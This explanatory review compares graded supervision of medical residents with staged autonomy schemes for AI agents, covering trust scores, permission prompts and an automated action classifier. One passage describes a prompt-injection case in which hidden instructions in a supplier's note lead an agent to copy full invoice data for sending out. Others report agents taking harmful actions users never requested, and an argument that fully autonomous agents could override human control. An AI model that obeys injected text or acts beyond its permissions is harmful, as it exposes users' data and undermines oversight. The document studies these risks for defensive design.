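Most of these studies compare one kind of supervision with another. The trials of ward rounds and night staffing roughly compare level 2 on ten Cate's scale (a supervisor in the room) with level 3 (a supervisor quickly available). Most of the VA operations without a scrubbed attending were at level 2, like the operations they were compared with. The results therefore provide little evidence about residents with no senior help within reach.

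Serious harm is also rare enough that even large studies can miss it. Kashner estimated 2 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, which would matter greatly across a national health system. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 58,000 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase of that size, and the Pennsylvania trial had about 800.

Combining studies does not always solve this. *Association of resident training with complication risk*, a meta-analysis of hip and knee replacements, reported 24 deaths among 7,485 patients whose operations involved residents and 66 among 25,283 whose operations did not. The risk ratio was 1.27, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 2.04, so residents' involvement could have done anything from reduce the risk of death by a fifth to double it.

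Errors are more common than deaths, but the number found depends on the research method. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* found reported drug errors in only 0.1 per cent of operations at one hospital. Studies that observe staff directly tend to find more. At that hospital, the risk was markedly higher when a supervised intern or resident gave the anaesthetic than when an attending did. Supervision did not make trainees as safe as their seniors there, although most of the errors were mild or moderate and none caused permanent harm.

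A study that follows only current patients can also miss harm caused by supervision. If residents learn less when an attending makes more of the decisions, the people harmed will be the patients they treat years later.

### Safety now and competence later

In *Twenty-four-hour intensivist staffing in teaching hospitals*, Kerlin and Halpern (2012) describe a tension between keeping current patients safe and training doctors who will treat future ones. They argue that medical education has recently reduced residents' autonomy to protect current patients, often without evidence that this helps.

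The case for graded autonomy is that every doctor must eventually make decisions alone. If that first happens after residency, there may be no supervisor nearby to notice a mistake. A resident who starts with suitable cases, while an attending is still in the building, can get used to the responsibility with less risk. Masten, Foss and Marshall had a similar worry about supervised learner drivers.

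Even a small loss of competence could outweigh the benefit of closer supervision. Suppose a surgeon does 1,000 operations during training and 10,000 afterwards. If closer supervision prevented 2 deaths during training, roughly as Kashner's estimate implies, an increase of only 0.2 deaths per 1,000 later operations would cancel the gain. Detecting an effect ten times that size would take 58,000 patients per group. Studies of current patients therefore cannot rule out such a loss of competence, though the calculation does not show that it occurs.

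Residents seem to be getting less independence. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* reports a 44 per cent fall in the urology cases that residents complete autonomously. *Comparison of Outcomes of Abdominal Wall Reconstruction* also describes closer supervision and less autonomy in surgery, which it links to limits on working hours, the patient safety movement and insurers' policies.

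Surveys suggest that many trainees feel unprepared. In the urology review, 64 per cent of chief residents said they could not do a robotic partial nephrectomy, which removes part of a kidney, without help. Goh and colleagues cite a survey in which, five months before the end of training, 92 per cent of American surgical residents reported gaps in their preparation. Fellowship directors, who oversee the advanced posts that many surgeons take after residency, considered 66 per cent of new fellows not ready to operate unsupervised for 30 minutes.

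These figures do not show that closer supervision is the cause, because operations have also become more complex and shorter working hours leave less time to practise. A surgeon who feels unprepared may also still be safe, since a cautious surgeon may ask for help sooner.

More direct support comes from a survey in which only 7.7 per cent of surgical residents felt confident doing common procedures independently. Those residents had completed significantly more operations without assistance. Working independently may have made them confident, but attendings may also have given more independence to residents who were already capable and confident. The studies of patient outcomes have the same selection problem.

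There is also some evidence against a decline. Kashner and colleagues cite a study of VA hospitals from 2004 to 2019 in which surgical residents' productivity rose over time, after allowing for the supervision they received. Goh and colleagues argue that their unsupervised residents' good results refute concerns about British surgical training. But supervisors had chosen those residents and their cases, so the results are weak evidence of how the average resident will manage the full range of patients after qualifying.

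A stronger test would follow residents trained under different amounts of supervision into independent practice and compare their patients' outcomes. Random assignment would matter because more capable residents tend to earn more autonomy and would probably have better results anyway. Kerlin and Halpern consider it necessary and ethical to study how night-time supervision affects current and future patients, since its benefits and risks are uncertain.

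## What lets a trainee doctor advance, and do those judgements predict patient outcomes?

Trainee doctors gain independence mainly when the senior doctors who work with them judge them ready. Only weak and mixed evidence suggests that these judgements predict deaths or complications among the trainees' later patients. In a large American study, scores on an exam taken after residency predicted deaths, but supervisors' ratings did not.

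### How supervisors decide

Supervisors make most entrustment decisions on the spot, about a single patient. Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* that the decision depends on the trainee but also on the supervisor, the task, the setting and how well the two know each other. A supervisor might let a resident do a lumbar puncture alone on a calm ten-year-old but stay in the room for a sick newborn.

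Supervisors weigh a trainee's capability, integrity, reliability, humility (asking for help and feedback) and agency (taking the initiative). Humility and agency can conflict, since a resident who asks about everything is not ready to work alone, but one who never asks may be dangerous. Integrity matters because a supervisor who leaves the room has to rely on the resident's account of what happened. Experienced supervisors often go by gut feeling, and many have had no training in making these decisions.

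Formal decisions give a resident standing permission, and a clinical competency committee usually makes them. This group of senior doctors reviews each resident's progress, typically twice a year in the United States. Kleijer and colleagues want committees to draw on direct observation, monitoring over time, structured conversations with the resident and the results of the resident's care.

One reason to combine opinions is that, in large collections of workplace ratings, differences between raters often explain more of the variation in scores than differences between trainees do. Kleijer and colleagues argue that some of this disagreement is useful because supervisors bring different expertise to what they see. But they also cite an experiment in which examiners changed a trainee's score after hearing one extra anecdote.

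### Formal and informal trust in the Netherlands

Dutch obstetrics and gynaecology training has used formal entrustment since 2005. Over six years, residents collect approvals for 74 activities, from caesarean sections to giving bad news. Residents request each approval through an electronic portfolio, with a short justification, and the programme director decides whether to grant it.

*The Role of Generic Competencies in the Entrustment of Professional Activities* (Van Loon, Teunissen and colleagues, 2016) analysed the reasons given for all 5,139 approvals of obstetric activities between January 2010 and April 2014. The reasons included the resident's experience in 59 per cent of approvals, technical performance in 20 per cent and a training course in 9 per cent. They included a general ability such as communication in only 26 approvals (0.5 per cent), and no reason was given for about a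 quarter.

"Experience" usually meant how many times the resident had performed the activity, or only watched it, rather than how well they had performed it. Some residents cited how many assessments they had completed but not the results. So the scheme worked partly like a learner driver's logbook. Directors may have considered more than they wrote down. The portfolios left out refusals, so the study can't show how strict the directors were.

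In a survey described in *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018), 53 of 54 Dutch programme directors were positive about giving residents responsibility in steps, but 32 of them disagreed that a resident with every approval is a competent gynaecologist. Some said communication and teamwork counted too little towards the approvals.

The same study included interviews with 12 senior doctors, who tended to prefer informal decisions because they could reverse them the next day, whereas a formal approval felt permanent. One described colleagues who knew that a resident had approval on paper but still thought, "I do not trust this resident to be completely responsible for my patient."

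The opposite mismatch can also occur, when a resident works alone before the portfolio permits it. This is more worrying because it bypasses the formal check, whereas ignoring an approval takes up some of the supervisor's time and limits the resident's independence.

A small study of Dutch dermatology residents found a similar gap between approval and practice. In *Do summative entrustment decisions actually lead to entrustment?*, Sigurdsson and ten Cate (2024) asked 24 residents about two hypothetical patients with simple skin problems. Most residents with level 4 approval, which should let them work unsupervised, said they could generally see such patients alone. But 36 per cent of those in university hospitals said they still had to request supervision.

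Dutch paediatrics introduced a more uniform procedure in 2017. It has only nine broad EPAs, and committees across the country follow the same steps, according to *Residents’ Experiences of Learning, Working, and Developing in Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Training*. *A National Process to Enhance the Validity of Entrustment Decisions* (Smit, de Hoog and colleagues, 2019) was an early evaluation in which 84 of 112 residents said their supervision often or always matched their level of training. The other 28 presumably saw a match less often, but the figures do not show whether they had too much supervision or too little. The evaluation also did not compare formal approvals with what happened on the wards.

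These differences matter more where no later test can catch a mistake. *Comparison of OBGYN postgraduate curricula and assessment methods* reports that Canadian obstetric residents must pass a final exam, whereas the Netherlands has dropped that requirement. Entrustment also means something different in Canada, where it shows that residents are progressing as expected for their stage and does not necessarily permit them to work alone.

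### How many paediatric residents are ready at graduation?

The best data on committees' judgements come from American paediatrics. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,987 residents at 23 programmes from 2015 to 2018. Committees judged how much supervision each resident needed for some of the specialty's 17 EPAs. The table shows the share of graduating residents the committees considered ready to work unsupervised.

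| Activity | Judged ready at graduation |
|---|---|
| Newborn care | 98% |
| Leading a team | 94% |
| Handing over patients | 94% |
| Health screening | 93% |
| Common acute illness | 93% |
| Managing information | 92% |
| Continuing care of well children | 91% |
| Quality improvement | 90% |
| Common procedures | 89% |
| Recognising surgical problems | 83% |
| Referring patients | 82% |
| Continuing care of chronic illness | 79% |
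| Resuscitation and stabilisation | 77% |
| Moving patients to adult care | 70% |
| Advising other health workers | 69% |
| Managing a practice | 63% |
| Behavioural and mental health | 53% |

Only 53 per cent of graduating residents were ready to handle behavioural and mental health problems on their own, so at least about 47 per cent were graduating without being ready for all 17 activities. American programmes had to report ratings of residents' abilities, but did not have to use them to decide who advanced.

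The percentages also depend on the threshold the researchers chose. For quality improvement, they counted anyone who could contribute to a team's project without direct coaching, a much lower standard than leading one. Committees could not assess the resident in 14 per cent of reports.

Schumacher and colleagues argue for holding residents to a fixed standard and letting the length of training vary. Residents who are ready early could work unsupervised while still in training or finish sooner, and others could take longer. A minimum learner period for drivers instead fixes the time and lets skill vary.

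If a programme did want to base graduation on these judgements, it would need to know how many activities to assess. Schumacher, Sklansky and Rissmiller (2026), in *Use of entrustable professional activities for reliable overall entrustment decisions*, studied this with 166,077 committee judgements of 4,250 residents at 48 programmes. They used a generalisability coefficient, which measures how far differences in residents' average ratings reflect lasting differences between them and not the particular activities assessed. In its simplest form:

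coefficient = V / (V + E/n)

V is the variation between residents in overall readiness, E is the remaining variation in their ratings across activities, and n is the number of activities. A coefficient of 1 means perfect reliability.

Six activities gave a coefficient of 0.8 and twelve gave 0.9, which fits the simple formula. If six activities give 0.8, E must be 1.5 times V, so twelve should give about 0.89 and one only 0.4. At graduation, programmes needed 9 to 13 activities to reach 0.9.

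A reliable average can still be wrong. The same committee judges every activity, so a good general impression of a resident could raise all the ratings and make them agree. An average can also hide a serious weakness, because a resident who is ready for twelve activities but not for resuscitation would still have a good overall score.

### Do the ratings predict what happens to patients?

Most research on whether judgements of residents predict patient outcomes uses milestones, the ratings that American residency programmes must report to their accreditor, ACGME. Unlike EPA judgements, milestones rate a resident's general abilities, such as medical knowledge or professionalism, usually on a five-point scale where 4 means ready for unsupervised practice.

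Milestone ratings and assessments of entrustable professional activities (EPAs) are related but not interchangeable. *Association of ACGME Milestones With Other Performance Measures in General Surgery* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, reports a correlation of 0.59 between them. Studies that compare milestone ratings with later patient outcomes are therefore only indirect evidence about EPAs. They also follow doctors after training, so they do not test whether a committee was right to let a resident do a particular procedure alone.

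*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,898 new hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients. The study linked their end-of-residency ratings and their scores on the internal medicine certification exam to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. It adjusted for differences between patients and compared doctors within the same hospital, so that a well-equipped hospital would not make its doctors look better.

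| Comparison | Change in deaths within 7 days (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| High rather than low overall milestone rating | +2.7% (−5.2% to +10.6%) |
| Top rather than bottom quarter on the exam | −8.0% (−13.0% to −3.1%) |

Overall, 3.5 per cent of patients died within seven days, so an 8 per cent relative reduction is about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. By 30 days, 8.8 per cent had died, and the relative reduction was 3.5 per cent, which is also about 3 per 1,000. This suggests that the high scorers' patients did not simply die a few weeks later, although the 30-day estimate is imprecise.

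Milestone ratings did not predict any of the outcomes, which also included readmissions and length of stay. This was true even of the medical knowledge rating, which should measure much the same thing as the exam. The confidence interval for the overall rating includes up to 5 per cent fewer deaths among patients of highly rated doctors, so the study does not rule out a modest link.

In *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), published by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), Gray says the findings support the view that a good standardised exam can give more meaningful feedback than evaluators' subjective judgements. ABIM has an interest in this conclusion because it runs the exam and employs Gray, but the comparison is still informative because the ratings and the exam scores were tested against the same patient outcomes.

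Even doctors in the bottom quarter of scores had passed the exam, according to Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024). The difference in deaths was therefore between patients of doctors who had all passed, so the study doesn't show that the pass mark is in the right place. Doctors also take the exam after residency, too late for supervisors to use the result when deciding which residents to leave alone with a patient.

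Kendrick and colleagues (2023) found no link between ratings and patient outcomes in general surgery either. They compared ratings from the final year of residency with the results of 12,400 common, high-risk operations in the surgeons' first two years of practice. About 5 per cent of patients died within 30 days, whether or not the surgeon's ratings had reached the proficient level. Ratings for technical skill alone were no better at predicting outcomes. The relative risk of death was 1.07, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.30, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

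In *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024) found a link between vascular surgeons' milestone ratings and major complications, but only in some training programmes. They followed 327 new surgeons who repaired 4,213 aortic aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. They used only the milestones that experts considered relevant to this operation, and compared surgeons with others from the same programme. The table shows how the odds of a major complication changed with each additional point in a surgeon's rating.

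| Programme's average rating | Odds ratio per extra point (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.50 (0.26 to 0.95) |
| 3.75 | 0.68 (0.44 to 1.03) |
| 4.00 | 0.92 (0.65 to 1.29) |
| 4.25 | 1.24 (0.77 to 2.00) |

The average programme had a mean rating of 3.97, and three-quarters had a mean of at least 3.77. The clear result at 3.50 therefore applies only to unusually low-scoring programmes, and ratings in a typical programme predicted little or nothing. A full point is also a large difference, at about three times the standard deviation within programmes. Smith and colleagues suggest that low-scoring programmes may use more of the scale and inflate their ratings less.

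Ratings from earlier in training may predict patient outcomes better. *The Predictive Performance of General Surgery Milestones on Post-Graduation Outcomes* (Wirtalla, Finn and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to look for patterns in the ratings of 278 general surgeons. The best predictors of death or serious complications were ratings from 12 to 18 months before graduation, including some for skill during operations and for ethics. But the model used 120 features of the ratings, and with so few surgeons, some could look predictive by chance. Other researchers would need to confirm the pattern in a new group.

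Ratings of communication and professionalism seem to predict how patients experience a doctor. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,349 doctors in their first year after residency. Doctors with higher communication ratings received the top overall score from about 83 per cent of patients, compared with 80 per cent for doctors with lower ratings. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Han and colleagues that linked low ratings to more patient complaints. These outcomes are closer than death rates to what supervisors see on the ward. However, the 2025 study included fewer than 3 per cent of eligible graduates, mostly because the others worked at places that did not use the survey.

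The meta-analysis by Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.08 between milestone ratings and patient outcomes in general surgery, which could easily be due to chance. The ratings are not good enough to be the only check on whether a doctor is safe to work alone.

### Why might the ratings predict so little?

Patient deaths depend on much more than the doctor. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of American licensing exams, attributes 5 per cent of the variation in patients' risk of death to differences between doctors and 12 per cent to differences between hospitals. Even perfect ratings of doctors would therefore predict little of the variation in that risk. But this limit can't fully explain the results of Gray and colleagues, because exam scores did predict deaths among the same patients.

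Another possible reason is that committees give nearly everyone similar ratings at the end of training. Wirtalla and colleagues found that general surgery residents' ratings were well spread out in the fourth year, but that final ratings differed little between stronger and weaker residents. Chen and colleagues used ratings from six months before graduation, partly to avoid lenient final ratings. They point out that programme directors may mistake level 4, a recommended goal, for a graduation requirement.

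Lenient ratings can hide a real difference between doctors. For example, half of a group of 100 new doctors might lose 30 patients per 1,000 and the other half 40. If a committee rated them all correctly, the gap between high- and low-rated doctors would be 10 deaths per 1,000. If it gave low ratings to only 10 of the weaker doctors, the gap would shrink to about 5.6, and researchers would have only 10 low-rated doctors to compare with the rest. Every low rating would still be correct, but a high rating would be weak evidence that a doctor was safe.

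Committees may give high ratings because they are reluctant to fail trainees. In *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, ten Cate and Taylor warn that supervisors promote struggling learners by default when they lack enough evidence to hold them back. Supervisors also tend to consider what failure would mean for the trainee and forget about future patients. Ten Cate and Taylor therefore want every EPA description to list what could go wrong if someone does the activity badly.

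But committees do sometimes give low ratings. Gorgas, Joldersma and colleagues (2024), in *Emergency Medicine Milestones Final Ratings Are Often Subpar*, found that graduating emergency residents often fell short of the target. The paediatric committees also recorded many doubts about graduating residents. Supervisors may be more willing to give a low rating when it won't stop anyone from graduating. If so, making graduation depend on the ratings could lead supervisors to rate less honestly.

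Leniency at graduation also can't fully explain the surgical result. According to Chen and colleagues, Kendrick's team used ratings from six months before the end of training, and these still did not predict complications or deaths.

A useful rating can also fail to predict patient outcomes if a low score leads to extra teaching and the resident improves. This could weaken the link between outcomes and ratings given during training, but it is a less convincing explanation for Gray's end-of-residency ratings, because programmes had no time left to help. The studies also cannot include patients of residents who never qualified, so they may miss the committees' most important decisions.

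Finally, supervisors and exams may measure different things, and the evidence supports using both. Every doctor answers comparable exam questions under the same conditions, while a supervisor sees different residents with different patients. An exam can't show whether a doctor calls for help in time, and a supervisor may not notice a gap in knowledge until a patient's case exposes it.

### When an entrustment expires

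Ten Cate and Taylor recommend an expiry rule, under which a hospital might require a resident who has done no lumbar punctures for a year to do the next one with a supervisor in the room. The time allowed without practice should depend on how quickly people lose the skill and how much harm a mistake could do.

No published figures seem to exist on how often hospitals apply this rule. In the Dutch obstetric interviews, supervisors described formal approval as fixed and adjusted supervision informally instead, which suggests that they rarely revisit an approval. Informal adjustment can protect patients when the supervisor knows the resident is out of practice. An expiry date would be most useful when the supervisor has just met the resident and may see only the approval in the portfolio.

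## How is the autonomy of AI agents staged today?

AI agents mostly gain autonomy informally today. Researchers and companies have published formal schemes for promoting agents to higher levels of autonomy, but none comes with evidence that it reduces harm. Many users approve each of an agent's actions at first and stop as they get used to it. Experiments suggest that people miss many dangerous requests even while they are still checking.

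### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy by what its user still has to do. Its example is an agent that helps someone research the economic impact of generative AI.

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a report.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
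3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

These levels describe how closely an agent is supervised, not what it is permitted to do. An agent that runs unattended but can only use a calculator therefore has high autonomy, even though it can do little damage.

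Feng and colleagues also propose an autonomy certificate, which would set the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may work in a particular setting. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would issue it. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at the stated level and no higher, and that body would then run its own tests. A change of model, prompt, tools or setting could invalidate the certificate, in which case the developer would have to renew it. Ten Cate and Taylor's rule for doctors instead bases expiry on time without practice.

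To find an agent's level, testers would first give it tasks without help. If it missed a set success rate, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed. This test measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work, but not how much harm it does. If the pass mark were 95 per cent, an invoice agent that paid 96 of 100 bills correctly without help would reach level 5, even if the other four payments went to fraudsters. Feng and colleagues offer no data on harm and leave open what should move an agent from one level to the next.

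### A promotion formula for each skill

Weber and Taneja (2026) try to fill that gap in *The Digital Apprentice*. Their scheme promotes an agent separately for each skill, much as hospitals entrust residents with one activity at a time.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Before L0 | Studies records of people's work and produces nothing | Guides what it infers |
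| L0 | Writes drafts that stay in a test area | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Prepares outputs for real use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| L2 | Acts alone under automatic monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

An agent needs only a person's permission to enter L0. After that, promotion depends mainly on how often people correct its work. The correction rate ρ (rho) is the number of corrected outputs divided by all outputs in a window, which is a fixed number of consecutive outputs. The agent moves up only if all four of these conditions hold:

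- ρ in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ in the latest window is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
- Enough outputs pass an automatic quality score, if a validated one exists.
- A person records their approval of the promotion.

Suppose a clerk checks an invoice agent's draft payments in windows of 50 and corrects 10 in the first window, then 8, 5 and 2 in the next three. The correction rate has fallen from 20 to 4 per cent. If the ceiling for corrections is 5 per cent and the agent's quality score is good, the agent qualifies for promotion, and a manager can decide whether to promote it. The ceiling and window size are invented, because Weber and Taneja let each organisation set its own.

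The system demotes a skill without a human decision when the correction rate passes a set limit or when the work looks too different from what the agent has handled before. To regain the higher level, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new approval.

Taken literally, the first condition would block an agent that never needed correcting, since a rate of zero cannot fall. That is easy to fix. The correction rate also depends on how carefully the clerk checks, which is a harder problem. If the agent made 10 mistakes in every window and an increasingly bored clerk caught 10, 8, 5 and then 2 of them, the agent would appear to be improving. Weber and Taneja recognise this and recommend planting occasional errors to see whether reviewers are still paying attention. The problem gets worse at L2, where nobody routinely checks the work, so a mistake counts towards demotion only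 if someone notices it or the automatic monitoring picks it up.

Weber and Taneja tested parts of the system in a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One AI model wrote professional advice and another graded the quality of the writing from 0 to 1. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system organised the professional's materials and methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and recovered when the system switched technique. The pilot did not test promotion or demotion, or measure harm.

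### Amazon's trust score

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that its cloud customers can build. The design scores each agent out of 100 on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25 per cent of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20 per cent each; and efficiency for 15 per cent.

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
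| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | Write, with human approval of high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with a review of anything unusual |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | Full access, with checks only afterwards |

Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in testing. To move up, it must keep its score five points above the next tier's lower limit for a whole window. It moves down as soon as its score drops to the lower limit of its current tier. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

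A high total score can hide a serious weakness, as residents' average ratings can. An agent with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80 and qualify as "trusted". AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety and immediately demotes any agent that falls below it.

Two other features address weaknesses in Weber and Taneja's scheme. The system mixes test cases with known right answers into the agent's live work, so the score does not depend entirely on reviewers noticing mistakes. A gateway outside the agent blocks any action the agent's tier does not allow. But people's judgements still affect the score. If operators reject 30 per cent of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70, whereas an operator who approves everything never triggers this limit.

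The trigger for leaving T1 is also questionable. An agent on probation can only read and list, so a good record there is weak evidence of how it will handle changes to files or accounts. Fifty actions is a small sample for finding rare errors. AWS reports no results from organisations that have used the design.

### A staged scheme for clinical AI

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of authority. At the first level, the AI monitors a patient's record and flags discrepancies. At the second, it may recommend changes, which a clinician reviews. At the third, it can act directly in a few clearly defined situations, still under supervision. Fixed clinical rules stay in place alongside the AI at every level.

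Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, how often reviewers change the AI's output, how long each review takes and how closely the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They also want extra checks on findings that could seriously harm a patient. However, they present the measures as ideas to validate later, set no thresholds for promotion and have no data on patient outcomes.

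### How users loosen control

The best data on practice come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI models. Part of the study covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically.

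People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have shifted to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which may be better than approving every step. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more interruptions regardless of how closely users watch. The study did not show whether users interrupted at the right moments or prevented any harm. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

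Users are granting agents more autonomy without a formal rule for when to do so. Users gain experience over time, but the agent may change in the meantime. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, rising smoothly as Anthropic released new models. Users did not seem to return to closer supervision with each new model, though Feng's certificate scheme would require it.

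This resembles the informal trust that Dutch supervisors described, and users do take the task into account. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access, but 56.1 per cent said they would never give an agent administrator rights and 61.7 per cent said they would never give it sensitive data. Many people therefore keep some fixed limits even as they relax others.

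Most agent use did not look especially risky in early 2026. Anthropic estimated that 73 per cent of the actions it sampled from business customers' agents had some human involvement and that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. An AI model classified the actions, and Anthropic warns that the model tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test work before using it, but they have less chance to do that when an agent makes payments.

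### How carefully do people check an agent's requests?

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

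Even a user who reads an agent's approval request carefully may not have enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the agent is allowed to send files, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

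One experiment tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0 per cent of the harmful requests. This fell to 43.3 per cent when the screen also showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5 per cent when it added the user's original instructions and a full log. Rearranging the same facts to make the consequence clear reduced the rate to 24.2 per cent, although this last improvement could be due to chance.

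People checked requests better with the clearest screen, but their median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds. They also approved fewer legitimate requests, 85.8 per cent instead of 91.7 per cent.

Setting rules in advance might save time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 per cent of those seven. Most of them allowed one that was fairly harmless, a call to the airport. Excluding that call, they allowed 32 per cent.

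Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked unrequested actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than people who decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they said yes two-thirds of the time. It is unclear why they were more permissive. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may have differed.

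A third experiment found much weaker checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

| Experiment | Harmful or unrequested actions shown | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, clearest screen | 6 of 12 | 24.2% |
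| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 86.4% |

People may check less carefully when bad requests are rare. The table cannot prove this because the tasks and participants also differed, but Anthropic's testers did become less careful as they saw more harmless requests. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer at work than in the first two experiments, so people may miss more of them than those experiments suggest. However, Anthropic's testers may have been less careful than people at work because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose.

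Poor checking also appears in reports of real problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the agent would do; some reports involved both. The study attributes automatic approval partly to the number of requests, which can reach hundreds per session. The reports don't show how often people use automatic approval safely, so we can't calculate its risk from them.

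### Replacing the human reviewer

Anthropic responded to poor checking by giving the job of review to an automated classifier. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, the classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the agent's proper area. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

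This is a large step in autonomy that no user or individual agent had to earn. Anthropic based the change on its own testing and applied it to whole groups of customers at once. However, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in a mode that skipped permission checks altogether, so auto mode would add supervision for those users.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Human reviewers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so in this test they added almost nothing to a good automated check. Anthropic still recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes themselves.

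Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures are the closest to outcome data for any arrangement described here, but they are weak evidence. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The figures also exclude sessions that were never flagged, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. The comparison also does not test staged autonomy, because it compares two kinds of supervision.

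Auto mode has a form of demotion. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users, who were the worst reviewers in the experiment, therefore end up reviewing some of the most suspicious sessions. They may read permission requests more carefully when they rarely see them, but Anthropic reports no test of this.

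### Should any agent reach full autonomy?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that no record of good performance should lead to the final stage, full autonomy. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. Such an agent could override human control or create security problems that its developers did not foresee. After examining how greater autonomy affects values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, they conclude that risks rise as people give up control. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy and prefer agents that leave people some control.

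One example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for war before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

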